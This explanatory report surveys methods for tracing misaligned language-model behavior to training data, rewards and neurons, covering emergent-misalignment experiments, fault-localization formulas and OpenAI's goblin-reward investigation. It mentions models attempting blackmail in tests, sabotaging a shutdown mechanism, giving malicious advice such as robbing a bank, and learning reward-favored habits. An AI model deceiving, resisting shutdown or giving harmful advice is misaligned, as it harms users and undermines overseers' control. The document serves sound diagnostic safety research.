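# Tracing the root causes of misaligned behavior through training data and model internals

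## What counts as the root cause of a model's misbehavior

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior comes from training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the output fits a huge body of examples and rewards. The trained model sometimes does things that neither its developers nor its users wanted, such as deceiving or flattering people, giving harmful advice or, in a test scenario, attempting blackmail. Researchers call this misaligned behavior. A root cause of the behavior is a factor that someone is able to change, and changing it while keeping everything else the same removes the behavior. Methods for finding root causes come from software engineering, where engineers have long worked on locating the faulty part of a program, and from machine learning,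 where researchers have built ways to trace a model's output back to its training data or internal computations.

### How a language model is made, and where a cause can lie

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every training stage, along with checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly text from the web and scientific PDFs. Midtraining continues on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter stage then trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had little training as an assistant.

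Post-training shapes how the model responds to prompts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example prompts and responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, and post-training began after roughly 47 days. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, which gives an idea of what it would cost to repeat the full training run with one component changed.

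The order of training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models. OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then RL. Apertus 1.5 went through RL before DPO and ended with a further alignment stage, and one branch of Olmo 3 skipped SFT. Tracing a misbehavior to DPO therefore places its origin at a different point in training depending on the model.

The cause can lie in any of these stages, or in particular examples within one. It can also lie outside the training data, for instance in the prompt. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. This looked like self-preservation until follow-up work traced much of the behavior to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The training code can contain a bug. For example, SFT programs usually hide the user's turns from the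 learning signal so that the model imitates only the assistant, and a mistake there would teach it to imitate users as well. The reward can also be wrong. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models with a grader that favored inaccurate answers, and the models became misaligned well beyond the topics of the training questions. The cause can also be a mechanism inside the network, meaning the activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) on which the behavior depends.

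These places often lie along one causal chain. A bad example alters the weights, the weights alter the activations, and the activations alter the answer. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) describes software failures as a similar chain, in which a defect in the code corrupts the program's state when it runs, and the corruption spreads until somebody sees a failure. An investigator can break such a chain at more than one link, which is one reason two people can name different causes and both be right.

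### Cause as a difference under intervention

In everyday use, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Zeller points out that this definition is far too broad, since it makes a program's entire code a cause of its crash, along with the electricity supply. He instead looks for the smallest difference between the actual world, where the failure occurs, and the closest possible world where it does not. Inspection alone therefore cannot establish a cause. Someone has to change the suspected cause and see the failure disappear. Anomalies found by comparing failing runs with successful ones are good places to look, but only an experiment can confirm that they are causes.

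Philosophers have worked out what the experiment must be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Its reading goes with the coming of storms because air pressure drives both, yet setting the needle by hand does nothing to the weather. Observing that a variable has a value is thus different from setting it, an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as *do*. When outcomes are partly random, one natural definition of the causal effect of changing X from x′ to x on an outcome Y is a difference between two expected values, with background conditions held the same:

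$$\text{effect} = E[Y \mid do(X = x)] - E[Y \mid do(X = x')]$$

An intervention must also affect the outcome only through X. A drug trial without a placebo breaks this rule, since patients may improve just because they swallowed something. Deleting ten thousand suspicious examples has a similar problem, because it also makes the training set smaller. In a retraining test, researchers remove the suspected data, train again and measure the behavior. They usually control for the smaller training set by comparing the result with a random deletion of the same size.

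In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened in this way at the pretraining stage. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems, replacing the documents they filtered out to keep the corpus the same size. Each test question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary data picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained without most AI-related text. A third model, trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, picked it 9% of the time. Some of the difference remained after identical SFT and DPO. The design supports a causal claim about AI-related text. It gives weaker support to the idea that ordinary web text makes models misaligned, because 45% is close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

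In these results, adding good documents did more than removing the suspect ones, which makes it hard to single out one cause. On the interventionist account, an omission can be a cause, as when a plant dies because a gardener didn't water it. The lack of good examples could therefore be called the cause here as fairly as the presence of bad ones. Experiments cannot settle which of the two someone should have fixed. Zeller makes the related point that a cause need not be an error. For example, a virus that arrives by e-mail causes an infection, but e-mail may legitimately contain anything. Calling something an error requires a specification of what is right, and nobody has written one for much of what a language model does.

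### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and duplicates

A factor is necessary for a behavior if removing it removes the behavior. It is sufficient if, given the rest of the training set, its presence is enough to produce the behavior. Suppose that a training set contains two copies of an example, A and B, that teaches a model to recommend a dangerous drug dose, and that one copy is enough to teach it. With invented numbers, four training runs would give:

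| Copies in the training set | Answers recommending the dangerous dose |
|---|---|
| A and B | 40% |
| A only | 40% |
| B only | 40% |
| Neither | 0% |

If training examples A and B are each sufficient to cause a misbehavior, an investigator who deletes only one of them and retrains will see no change. Testing examples one at a time would therefore suggest that neither is responsible, although together they account for the whole effect. The root cause is the pair, because both must be removed to prevent the misbehavior.

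This matters because the most basic measure of an example's influence asks exactly the question that fails. *Leave-one-out* influence, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines it, is the change in the model's loss (its error on a test case) when developers train without one example:

$$I(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}};\, \theta_{D \setminus z_i}) - L(z_{\text{test}};\, \theta_D)$$

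Here θ stands for the weights after training, D for the full data set and D∖zᵢ for the same set without example zᵢ. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) prove that this quantity is zero for every example in a simplified model where examples fall into groups of at least two interchangeable members. They also work out the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over all the orders in which the examples could be added, and so divides credit equally among interchangeable examples. In the table above, A comes before B in half of the orders and adds 40 points when it does, so each copy gets 20. With a thousand copies, each would get 0.04, too little to notice in practice.

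Real near-duplicates are not perfectly interchangeable, and a model usually learns a little more from a second copy, so the exact zero holds only in the idealized case. Still, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the influence of a coherent group of examples is often larger than the sum of its members' separate influences. In the extreme, the cause is diffuse, meaning it is spread over so many examples that removing any small set of them leaves the behavior in place.

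### What produces the output, and what put it there

People who ask why a model misbehaved may want to know what in the model produces the output now, or what in training put it there. These questions require different experiments. To answer the first, a researcher keeps the weights fixed, changes activations while the model runs, and checks whether the output changes. Answering the second requires changing the training, or at least having a good estimate of what such a change would do.

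Wang and colleagues traced the same models' misbehavior both to training data and to a mechanism inside the model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice, so they knew which data caused the misbehavior, and they could then suppress it by pushing activations away from an internal feature that they call a "toxic persona". The feature was active in all the broadly misaligned models they examined, whether the training data had been about health, law, cars or code. The same mechanism can evidently arise from many different datasets, so finding it does not identify which data caused the misbehavior.

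Further training can correct a model's misbehavior without removing its root cause. After training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained it further on 200 harmless examples, and the misalignment went away. That may be enough for a developer who needs a safe model soon, but the insecure code is unchanged, so the next model trained on it will have the same problem.

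### Emergent misalignment as the usual test case

To check whether a tracing method works, researchers need cases where they already know the cause. They create these cases by planting a cause, and they most often use emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. According to Wang and colleagues, Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

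Wang and colleagues extended the result to eight fields of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 user questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it proposed robbing a bank. The questions were the same in every version, so the difference must come from the answers, which makes this one of the cleanest interventions in the field.

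In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define the phenomenon more strictly. Both the prompt and the bad content must fall outside the subject of the training data, and the change must be in behavior rather than a loss of ability. A model that was trained on bad medical advice and gives more of it does not qualify. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen data sets known to induce the effect and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst attainable). On the same data, Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture. So even planted data is enough to cause the effect only with particular models and training methods. Researchers still dispute why such narrow data has such broad effects.

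A planted cause is much easier to find than a natural one. Experimenters put the bad examples in one small data set, train on it last, and keep the model from just before that stage for comparison. They also know that the cause is in the data. Someone investigating a deployed model may have to search trillions of tokens from several training stages, with no clean earlier version to compare against, and the cause may be in the prompt instead. The effects of natural data also seem less clear-cut: when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A tracing method that fails on planted data is therefore unlikely to work on natural data, and success on planted data is encouraging but limited evidence that it will.

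### Misbehavior as a measured rate

A test of a conventional program passes or fails, and it should give the same result every time it runs on the same input. Zeller even writes, "Without determinism, there is no way to prove causality." Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the same question may get a decent answer nine times and an alarming one the tenth. Researchers therefore ask each question many times and count the misaligned answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a typical protocol, with 56 open-ended questions and 1,000 answers to each, sampled at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). Another language model, GPT-4o, scores each answer for alignment, and an answer that scores below 30 counts as misaligned.

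The share of misaligned answers is an estimate with a sampling error. If the answers are independent, the standard error of a rate p from n answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true rate of 5% and 440 answers, the standard error is about one percentage point, so measured rates between 3% and 7% would be unsurprising. With 56,000 answers it falls to about a tenth of a point, but that somewhat overstates the precision, because we learn little from a thousand answers to one question about how the model would handle a different question.

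Training is also random, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models if they use different starting weights or a different order of examples. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per data set, and they state that their confidence intervals leave this variation out. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error, but halving it takes about four times as many trained models.

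The measured misalignment rate also depends on how answers are judged. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on odd but harmless data. The rate was 5.88% after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological material. A rate of 5% after fine-tuning could therefore have nothing to do with malicious content in the data.

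A single rate can also hide which behavior changed. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight questions used most often in this research. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behavior, such as deception or flattery, differed by more than 0.20 on their scale. It makes sense to decide which behavior to explain before looking for its cause.

Zeller's demand for determinism is therefore stricter than necessary. Defining an effect as a difference between expected values works for random outcomes, provided that the investigator samples enough answers, repeats the training where possible, and scores both models with the same judge. But "removing the behavior" has to mean something weaker for a model than for a program. The rate of the behavior should fall, by more than chance variation would explain, to about the level of a comparable model that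 never had the suspected cause, and that level may well be above zero.

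## Ranking suspects by comparing failing and passing runs

If a model misbehaves in 5% of its answers, an investigator can compare those runs with the 95% that were acceptable. Software engineers have long debugged programs this way, using a method called spectrum-based fault localization. The method records which parts of a system were active in each run (the "spectrum") and ranks the parts by how closely their activity correlates with failure. It doesn't require understanding what any part does, which makes it attractive for neural networks, whose parts are numbers with no readable source code.

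### Four counts and three formulas

The engineer starts with a set of tests, some of which fail, and runs them all while a tool records which parts of the program each test executes. The parts may be statements, blocks of statements or whole functions. In a neural network they are usually neurons, the small units that each combine many inputs into one activation. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations*, define four counts for each part:

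- $e_f$: failing runs in which the part is active
- $e_p$: passing runs in which the part is active
- $n_f$: failing runs in which the part is inactive
- $n_p$: passing runs in which the part is inactive

A formula turns these counts into a suspiciousness score, and the engineer inspects the parts from the highest score down. One of the best-known formulas, Tarantula, compares the share of failing runs that use a part with the share of passing runs that use it:

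$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{e_f/(e_f+n_f)}{e_f/(e_f+n_f) + e_p/(e_p+n_p)}$$

Ochiai and D* (also written DStar) use the same counts differently:

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{e_f}{\sqrt{(e_f+n_f)(e_f+e_p)}} \qquad D^* = \frac{e_f^{\,*}}{e_p+n_f}$$

The star in D* is an exponent that the user picks, usually 2 or 3. Suppose that 20 runs fail and 80 pass, and that three units have the following activity:

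| Unit | Active in failing runs | Active in passing runs | Tarantula | Ochiai | D*, exponent 2 | D*, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 7.7 | 139 |
| B | 10 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 8.3 | 83 |
| C | 1 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Tarantula ranks C highest, while Ochiai ranks it lowest. Tarantula's score depends only on the ratio between the shares of failing and passing runs in which a unit is active. C is active in 5% of failing runs and no passing runs, so it scores 0.05/(0.05 + 0) = 1. A unit active in all 20 failing runs and no passing runs would get the same score, even though it could explain every failure and C could explain only one in 20. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), which applies the method to models that control robots from images and instructions, includes an example of such a unit, a block of code that runs in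 every failing test and no passing test and scores 1.000.

The Ochiai score depends partly on how many failures a unit could explain. It is the square root of the product of two fractions: the share of failures in which the unit is active and the share of the unit's active runs that fail. For C these fractions are 0.05 and 1, so its score is about 0.22.

Ochiai looks like the safer choice here, because C's perfect Tarantula score comes from a single run. If C's activity had nothing to do with failure, that run would still have had a one in five chance of failing. A large network may have thousands of units that are active this rarely, and hundreds of them would get a perfect score by luck. But failures can have several causes, and if C did cause that one failure, Ochiai would rank it too low. D*'s ranking also depends on the exponent. An exponent of 2 puts B above A, but an exponent of 3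 reverses them.

### The record on real software bugs

Zou and colleagues tested Ochiai and D* on 357 real faults from five open-source Java projects that average 138,000 lines of code. They treated the statements that developers later changed as the faulty ones, and counted a fault as found if any of those statements ranked high enough. Ochiai ranked a faulty statement first for 4% of the faults, in the top five for 31% and in the top ten for 44%. D* did almost the same, with 5%, 31% and 43%. On average, a developer working down either list would examine 3.3% of the program before reaching the fault, which is 3,300 statements in a program of 100,000.

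Ties partly explain the poor result at the top of the list. Statements in the same block always run together, so they have the same four counts and every formula gives them the same score.

The task is easier when the answer can be coarser or the search area smaller. Shi, Li and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Fault Localization with a Functionality-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework*, asked only for the faulty method (a named function within a Java class). Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMLOC*, gave each technique a single Python function, about 36 lines long on average, and asked for the faulty line. These are the results for Ochiai:

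| Study | What the technique had to find | Real faults | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | A statement in a whole program | 357 | 4% | 31% | 44% |
| Shi and colleagues | A method in a whole program | 381 | 21% | 51% | – |
| Yang and colleagues | A line in one function | 809 | 16% | 63% | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Zou and colleagues rank a tied statement by its expected position, while Yang and colleagues use its worst possible position. The Python bugs are also hard for this method by design, since each is a wrong operator, constant or name inside an expression, and fixing it doesn't change the code's structure. In 23% of those programs, the faulty line ties with at least half of the lines that the tests run, and Ochiai ranks it first in only 2% of these cases.

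Better methods now exist for ordinary code. Zou and colleagues combined seven families of techniques and ranked a faulty statement first for 20% of their faults. Shi and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, describe the failing function and then rank the methods that matched the description. The model ranked the faulty method first for 60% of the faults. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, language models that were given the function, its tests and the error messages identified the right line 82% of the time. The language models could do this because source code has a readable meaning. An investigator can't read a million neurons in the same way, so there are fewer alternatives to the counting method for neurons than for software.

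The method's record on software is a discouraging baseline. When it had to search a whole program, its first suggestion was wrong about 19 times in 20, even though the engineers had a complete list of what ran and knew that a fault existed and where it was.

### From statements to neurons

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, were the first to apply the formulas to neural networks. A statement either runs or doesn't, but a neuron produces a number, so they counted a neuron as active on an input if its activation exceeded a threshold. A run failed if the network misclassified an image. They then computed the four counts for each neuron in the hidden layers (those between input and output) and scored the neuron with Tarantula, Ochiai or D* (exponent 3).

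The experiments used six small image classifiers. Three classified handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. These had 18,680 to 27,420 trainable parameters and were at least 95% accurate. The other three sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set into ten classes. They had up to 1.25 million trainable parameters and were 70% to 76% accurate.

The researchers could not check the ranking directly, because nobody knew which neurons in these networks were faulty, if any were. Instead, they took images that the network already classified correctly and altered the pixels slightly to raise the activations of the most suspicious neurons. If those neurons mattered for errors, the network should make more mistakes on these images than on images altered in the same way for random neurons. On the largest digit network, with ten target neurons, accuracy on the altered images was 23% for Tarantula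 and 20% for Ochiai, compared with 75% for random neurons. On one of the photograph networks, the figures were 20% and 16%, compared with 79%. The random neurons were spread similarly across the layers, which makes them a good control because neurons near the output tend to affect the answer more.

D* worked on the digits but did no better than random on the photographs. Eniser and colleagues note that in one of the photograph networks it picked mostly neurons in early layers. The formula may be another cause. A neuron that is active in every run has $n_f = 0$, and cubing $e_f$ gives it a very large score when failures are common. With 300 failures in 1,000 runs, roughly the error rate on the photographs, such a neuron scores about 38,600. A neuron active in half of the failures and 2.5% of the passing runs scores only about 20,100, though it is far more informative. At the 5% error rate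 of the digit networks, the informative neuron scores higher.

The experiment shows that images which activate the suspicious neurons tend to fool the network, but not that these neurons caused the original mistakes. Altering an image changes many neurons at once, not just the suspects. Eniser and colleagues found that the altered images often raised the activation of the next neurons on the list as well. A stronger test would be to plant a fault in known neurons, or to correct the suspects and see whether the original errors go away.

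### Following paths through the network

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that DeepFault looks at neurons one by one and depends on an arbitrary threshold. A highly active neuron may have little to do with the answer if the connections leading out of it are weak. They therefore begin with relevance, which measures how much each neuron contributed to a particular output. The calculation starts at the output and works backward, dividing the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that fed it:

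$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i x_i w_{ik}} R_k$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation of neuron j, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 0.8, they get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2.

In each layer, the method keeps the smallest set of neurons whose relevance adds up to more than 70% of the output score. It then ranks these critical neurons using the suspiciousness formulas, and the top ones from successive layers form a suspicious path. To test a path, the researchers alter images to activate its neurons layer by layer, while keeping those in earlier layers active. They define a neuron as active if its activation is above zero.

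The paper reports a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for its best version and 89.90% for DeepFault. Each rate is the share of altered images the network misclassified that also activated the flagged neurons, averaged over six networks and three list lengths. Since the procedure alters the images to activate those neurons, a high rate mostly means that the altering worked, not that the method found faults. On one photograph network, DeepFault with Ochiai has a rate of 100%, although the network still classified more than 99% of the altered images correctly.

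Accuracy on the altered images is more informative, and it favors the path method. With Tarantula and 50 neurons, accuracy in the largest photograph network was 86% for DeepFault and 31% for the path method. But the path method was compared with DeepFault and a simpler version of itself, not with random paths, and the two methods did not alter images equally. On the digits, with ten neurons, the path method changed the pixels more than twice as much in total as DeepFault did. Hashemifar and colleagues also note that no classifier is always right, so a wrong answer need not mean that the network contains a fault.

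### Language models

Language model researchers also compare good and bad runs, but they often measure how strongly a unit acts instead of whether it is on. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. The researchers sampled several answers to each of many trivia questions and sorted them into true and false. On the tokens that contained the answer, they measured the size of each neuron's output relative to its layer's total output. They then trained a simple classifier to predict false answers from these measurements, with a penalty that pushed the classifier's weights for most neurons to zero.

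In all six models, which had between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, fewer than one neuron in a thousand kept a nonzero weight. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the selected neurons predicted whether an answer to a trivia question was false with 81% accuracy, compared with 61% for the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons also did better than random ones on biomedical questions in every model. They did worse only in Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where they scored 43% and the random neurons scored 51%.

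A neuron that the classifier left out may still help cause the behavior. If two neurons carry the same information, the penalty favors keeping only one. A leave-one-out test can miss duplicate training examples in a similar way, because removing one leaves the other in place.

Gao and colleagues note that prediction shows only a correlation, so they also intervened, multiplying the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 while the model was running. With larger factors, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions, though not every curve rose steadily. This is useful evidence, and two of these behaviors are misalignment in the ordinary sense. It also shows that neurons scored on one behavior can affect a broader one, since the researchers selected these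 neurons for factual errors and found an effect on compliance in general.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, stayed closer to the original counts. They had the small model Gemma-2-2b write Python functions and used tests to decide which attempts passed. They then ranked sparse autoencoder latents, which are directions learned from the model's activations and meant to represent recognizable features. Each latent's score was the share of failing runs in which it was active minus the share of passing runs in which it was active. The top latent scored 20 percentage points. Removing it from the model corrected only 2.2% of the errors, fewer than removing a control latent that did not distinguish failing from passing runs.

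Reversing the subtraction gave the latent most closely associated with correct code. Removing it broke 84% of the solutions that had been right, compared with 19% for the control. Without it, the model often wrote only comments or nothing, so the latent seems to be necessary for writing any code at all. If so, it causes correct code only in the broad sense that the electricity supply causes a crash in Zeller's example. Strengthening the latent fixed 4% of the wrong solutions and broke 15% of the right ones.

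*A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not use passing runs. It locates "buggy neurons" in code-writing models by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the neuron would alter the output. To score highly, a neuron must be both active in the failure and able to influence it. Repairing the neurons found this way improved exact-match scores for CodeLlama-7B by 4.0% to 12.4% on one coding task. However, the method requires a correct next token, which a programming exercise supplies but which has no single equivalent when a model should have declined to flatter someone.

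### Why a high score may not point to a cause

All the suspiciousness formulas measure association, which is why *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) calls the method "fundamentally associational". An example from Yang and colleagues shows how the method goes wrong. In a Python function meant to turn a list of numbers into probabilities, one line adds the largest number to each entry instead of subtracting it. The error cancels out for small inputs, so two tests pass, but large inputs make the values overflow and two tests fail.

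All four tests run the same lines, so the four counts are the same for every line and the formulas can't rank one line above another. Yang and colleagues therefore count violated conditions instead of executed lines. The condition "the outputs are probabilities" is violated in both failing tests and neither passing test, so its Ochiai score is 1. The real mistake violates the condition "the shifted numbers are not positive" in all four tests, so that condition scores 0.71. The symptom ranks above the cause because the mistake also happens in the passing runs, where it does no harm. Only changing the code can show which one is the cause. Correcting the faulty line makes all the tests pass, but the two failing tests still fail after a patch at the output.

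Something similar should be common in language models. If an early layer encodes a request incorrectly and a late layer turns that error into harmful advice, the late units will correlate with the failure at least as strongly as the early ones. DeepFault even breaks ties in favor of later layers. One argument for this is that later layers represent more meaningful features, but the rule also favors units downstream of the cause.

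The problem of lines that run in every test is worse in a network, because most neurons are active to some degree on every input. A language model also computes new activations for each token. If tokens were independent, a neuron that exceeds its threshold on only 1% of them would still be active at least once in more than 99% of 500-token answers. Its shares of failing and passing runs would be nearly equal, and Tarantula would score it at about 0.5 whatever its effect on the output. A higher threshold helps somewhat. Relevance and graded contributions work better, because they keep information that an on/off count discards. Even so, when Tahimic and Cheng ranked latents by strength of activation, the best ones separated right from wrong code only modestly, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

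A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated features. Tahimic and Cheng mention one that can respond to Python syntax, academic citations, web requests and Korean text. If the failing prompts happen to contain more Korean than the passing ones, the neuron gets a high score for a reason unrelated to the failure. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such features but only partly succeed, since the latent that best predicted wrong code also responded to foreign-language text. Gu and colleagues address the problem by changing several neurons together, because they see the relationship between neurons and pieces of knowledge as many-to-many.

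The subject of the prompts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model gives bad advice mostly on medical questions. Neurons that represent medicine will look suspicious, although they are just as active when the medical advice is good. An investigator can remove this confounder by comparing good and bad answers to the same question, which are easy to get by random sampling. But the two runs are identical until the sampler picks a different token, so whatever made the bad answer likely was present in both, and the counts can't reveal it.

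Several causes can also hide one another. Navaratnarajah and colleagues list cases where either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, where one fault causes it before another can, and where later code masks an error. To handle these cases, they change the program and check whether the failing test's outcome changes. A part's responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest set of parts, including it, that must change for the outcome to change. If two faults are each enough to cause the failure, each therefore has a responsibility of one half. On real Java bugs, their tool did 16% better than the strongest earlier tools that alter code, both in the number of faults ranked first and in average ranking.

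A program with n parts has 2ⁿ possible sets of changes, too many to test, so researchers test a sample. The problem is far worse for a neural network. Testing a million neurons one at a time on 100 prompts would take 100 million runs, before testing any pairs. Running the same 100 prompts once gives the four counts for all million neurons, so a suspiciousness ranking takes little compute and can help researchers decide where to intervene first.

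## Tracing faults in rewards, training programs and agent runs

An investigator can also compare failing and passing cases without examining the network's internals. The possible causes are then things outside the network, such as a reward, a setting in the training program or a step that an AI agent took during a task. There are far fewer of these than neurons, and people can read them.

### A reward that favored goblins

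In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that its models were putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, and it was easy to study because a program can count how often a word appears, while detecting deception takes judgment. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced the habit to a reward.

The first sign came after GPT-5.1 launched in November. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look alarming at the time. The rise with GPT-5.4 was bigger, and staff then looked into where the mentions were coming from.

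ChatGPT let users pick a personality, which added instructions to the prompt. The "Nerdy" instructions told the model, among other things, to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so goblins were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere:

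$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Like a suspiciousness ranking of lines of code, this comparison of personalities shows only correlation. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, and the instructions themselves encourage whimsy. But PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that goblin mentions also grew between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, though they fell under Efficient and Professional.

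OpenAI therefore suspected the training that taught models to follow personality instructions. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

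Comparing responses to the same task rules out the subject of the question as an explanation. It doesn't prove that the reward favored the word itself, because a response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the otherwise unchanged response again. It doesn't mention trying this, nor does it give the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favoring creatures. If there were only 21 and the reward had no preference, 16 or more would favor creatures about once in 75 tries.

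The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, so it didn't explain the goblins elsewhere. Staff therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior. But switching the prompt on and off is an intervention on the prompt, not on the reward. To test the reward's effect, OpenAI would have had to train the model again without it. Both rates could also have risen because of a common cause, such as other training data that often mentioned goblins.

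The ChatGPT figures also suggest that the spread was only partial. A rise of 3,881% is a 40-fold increase, while mentions under the default personality did not double. The figures compare two finished models in everyday use, so they may not match what happened within one training run.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward made playful responses more likely, and some of them mentioned creatures. Developers then used rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which made mentions of creatures even more likely. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

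The loop would explain why GPT-5.5 had the habit although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, and by launch it had already learned from the data. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did with the Nerdy responses left out. Launching without the personality comes close to an intervention on the prompt, and the result shows that the Nerdy prompt was not necessary for the behavior. It doesn't show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the fine-tuning data.

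OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. The drop is weak evidence about the reward's role. If Nerdy's users moved to other personalities and saw goblins at the ordinary rate, mentions would fall by about 66% whatever had caused the habit. OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. A model trained after these changes would be the closest thing to a retraining test, but OpenAI gives no mention rate for one. Even a large fall wouldn't show which of the two changes had worked.

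OpenAI settled for instructing GPT-5.5 in Codex never to talk about goblins and similar creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction. This suppresses the habit but leaves its cause in the model's weights.

The reward very probably caused the surge under Nerdy. It plausibly also caused the smaller rise elsewhere, but the evidence for that is weaker.

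### Faults in the training program

Nobody intended the preference built into the goblin reward, but the training itself ran normally. Programming mistakes can also spoil a model, and software engineers have built tools to find them. At each step, the training program measures the network's error with a loss function, calculates the gradient of that error with respect to each weight, and changes the weights by an amount that depends on the learning rate. If the learning rate is far too high or the loss function doesn't suit the task, the network may learn badly or not at all.

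*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) records a network's activations, weights, gradients, loss and accuracy during training. It checks them for signs of trouble, such as infinite or undefined values, weights that stop changing or a loss that starts to rise, and reports the layer and phase of training where the trouble appeared. On 40 faulty models from Stack Overflow and GitHub, it detected a problem in 34 and located it in 21. The best built-in check in the Keras library detected 32 but located none.

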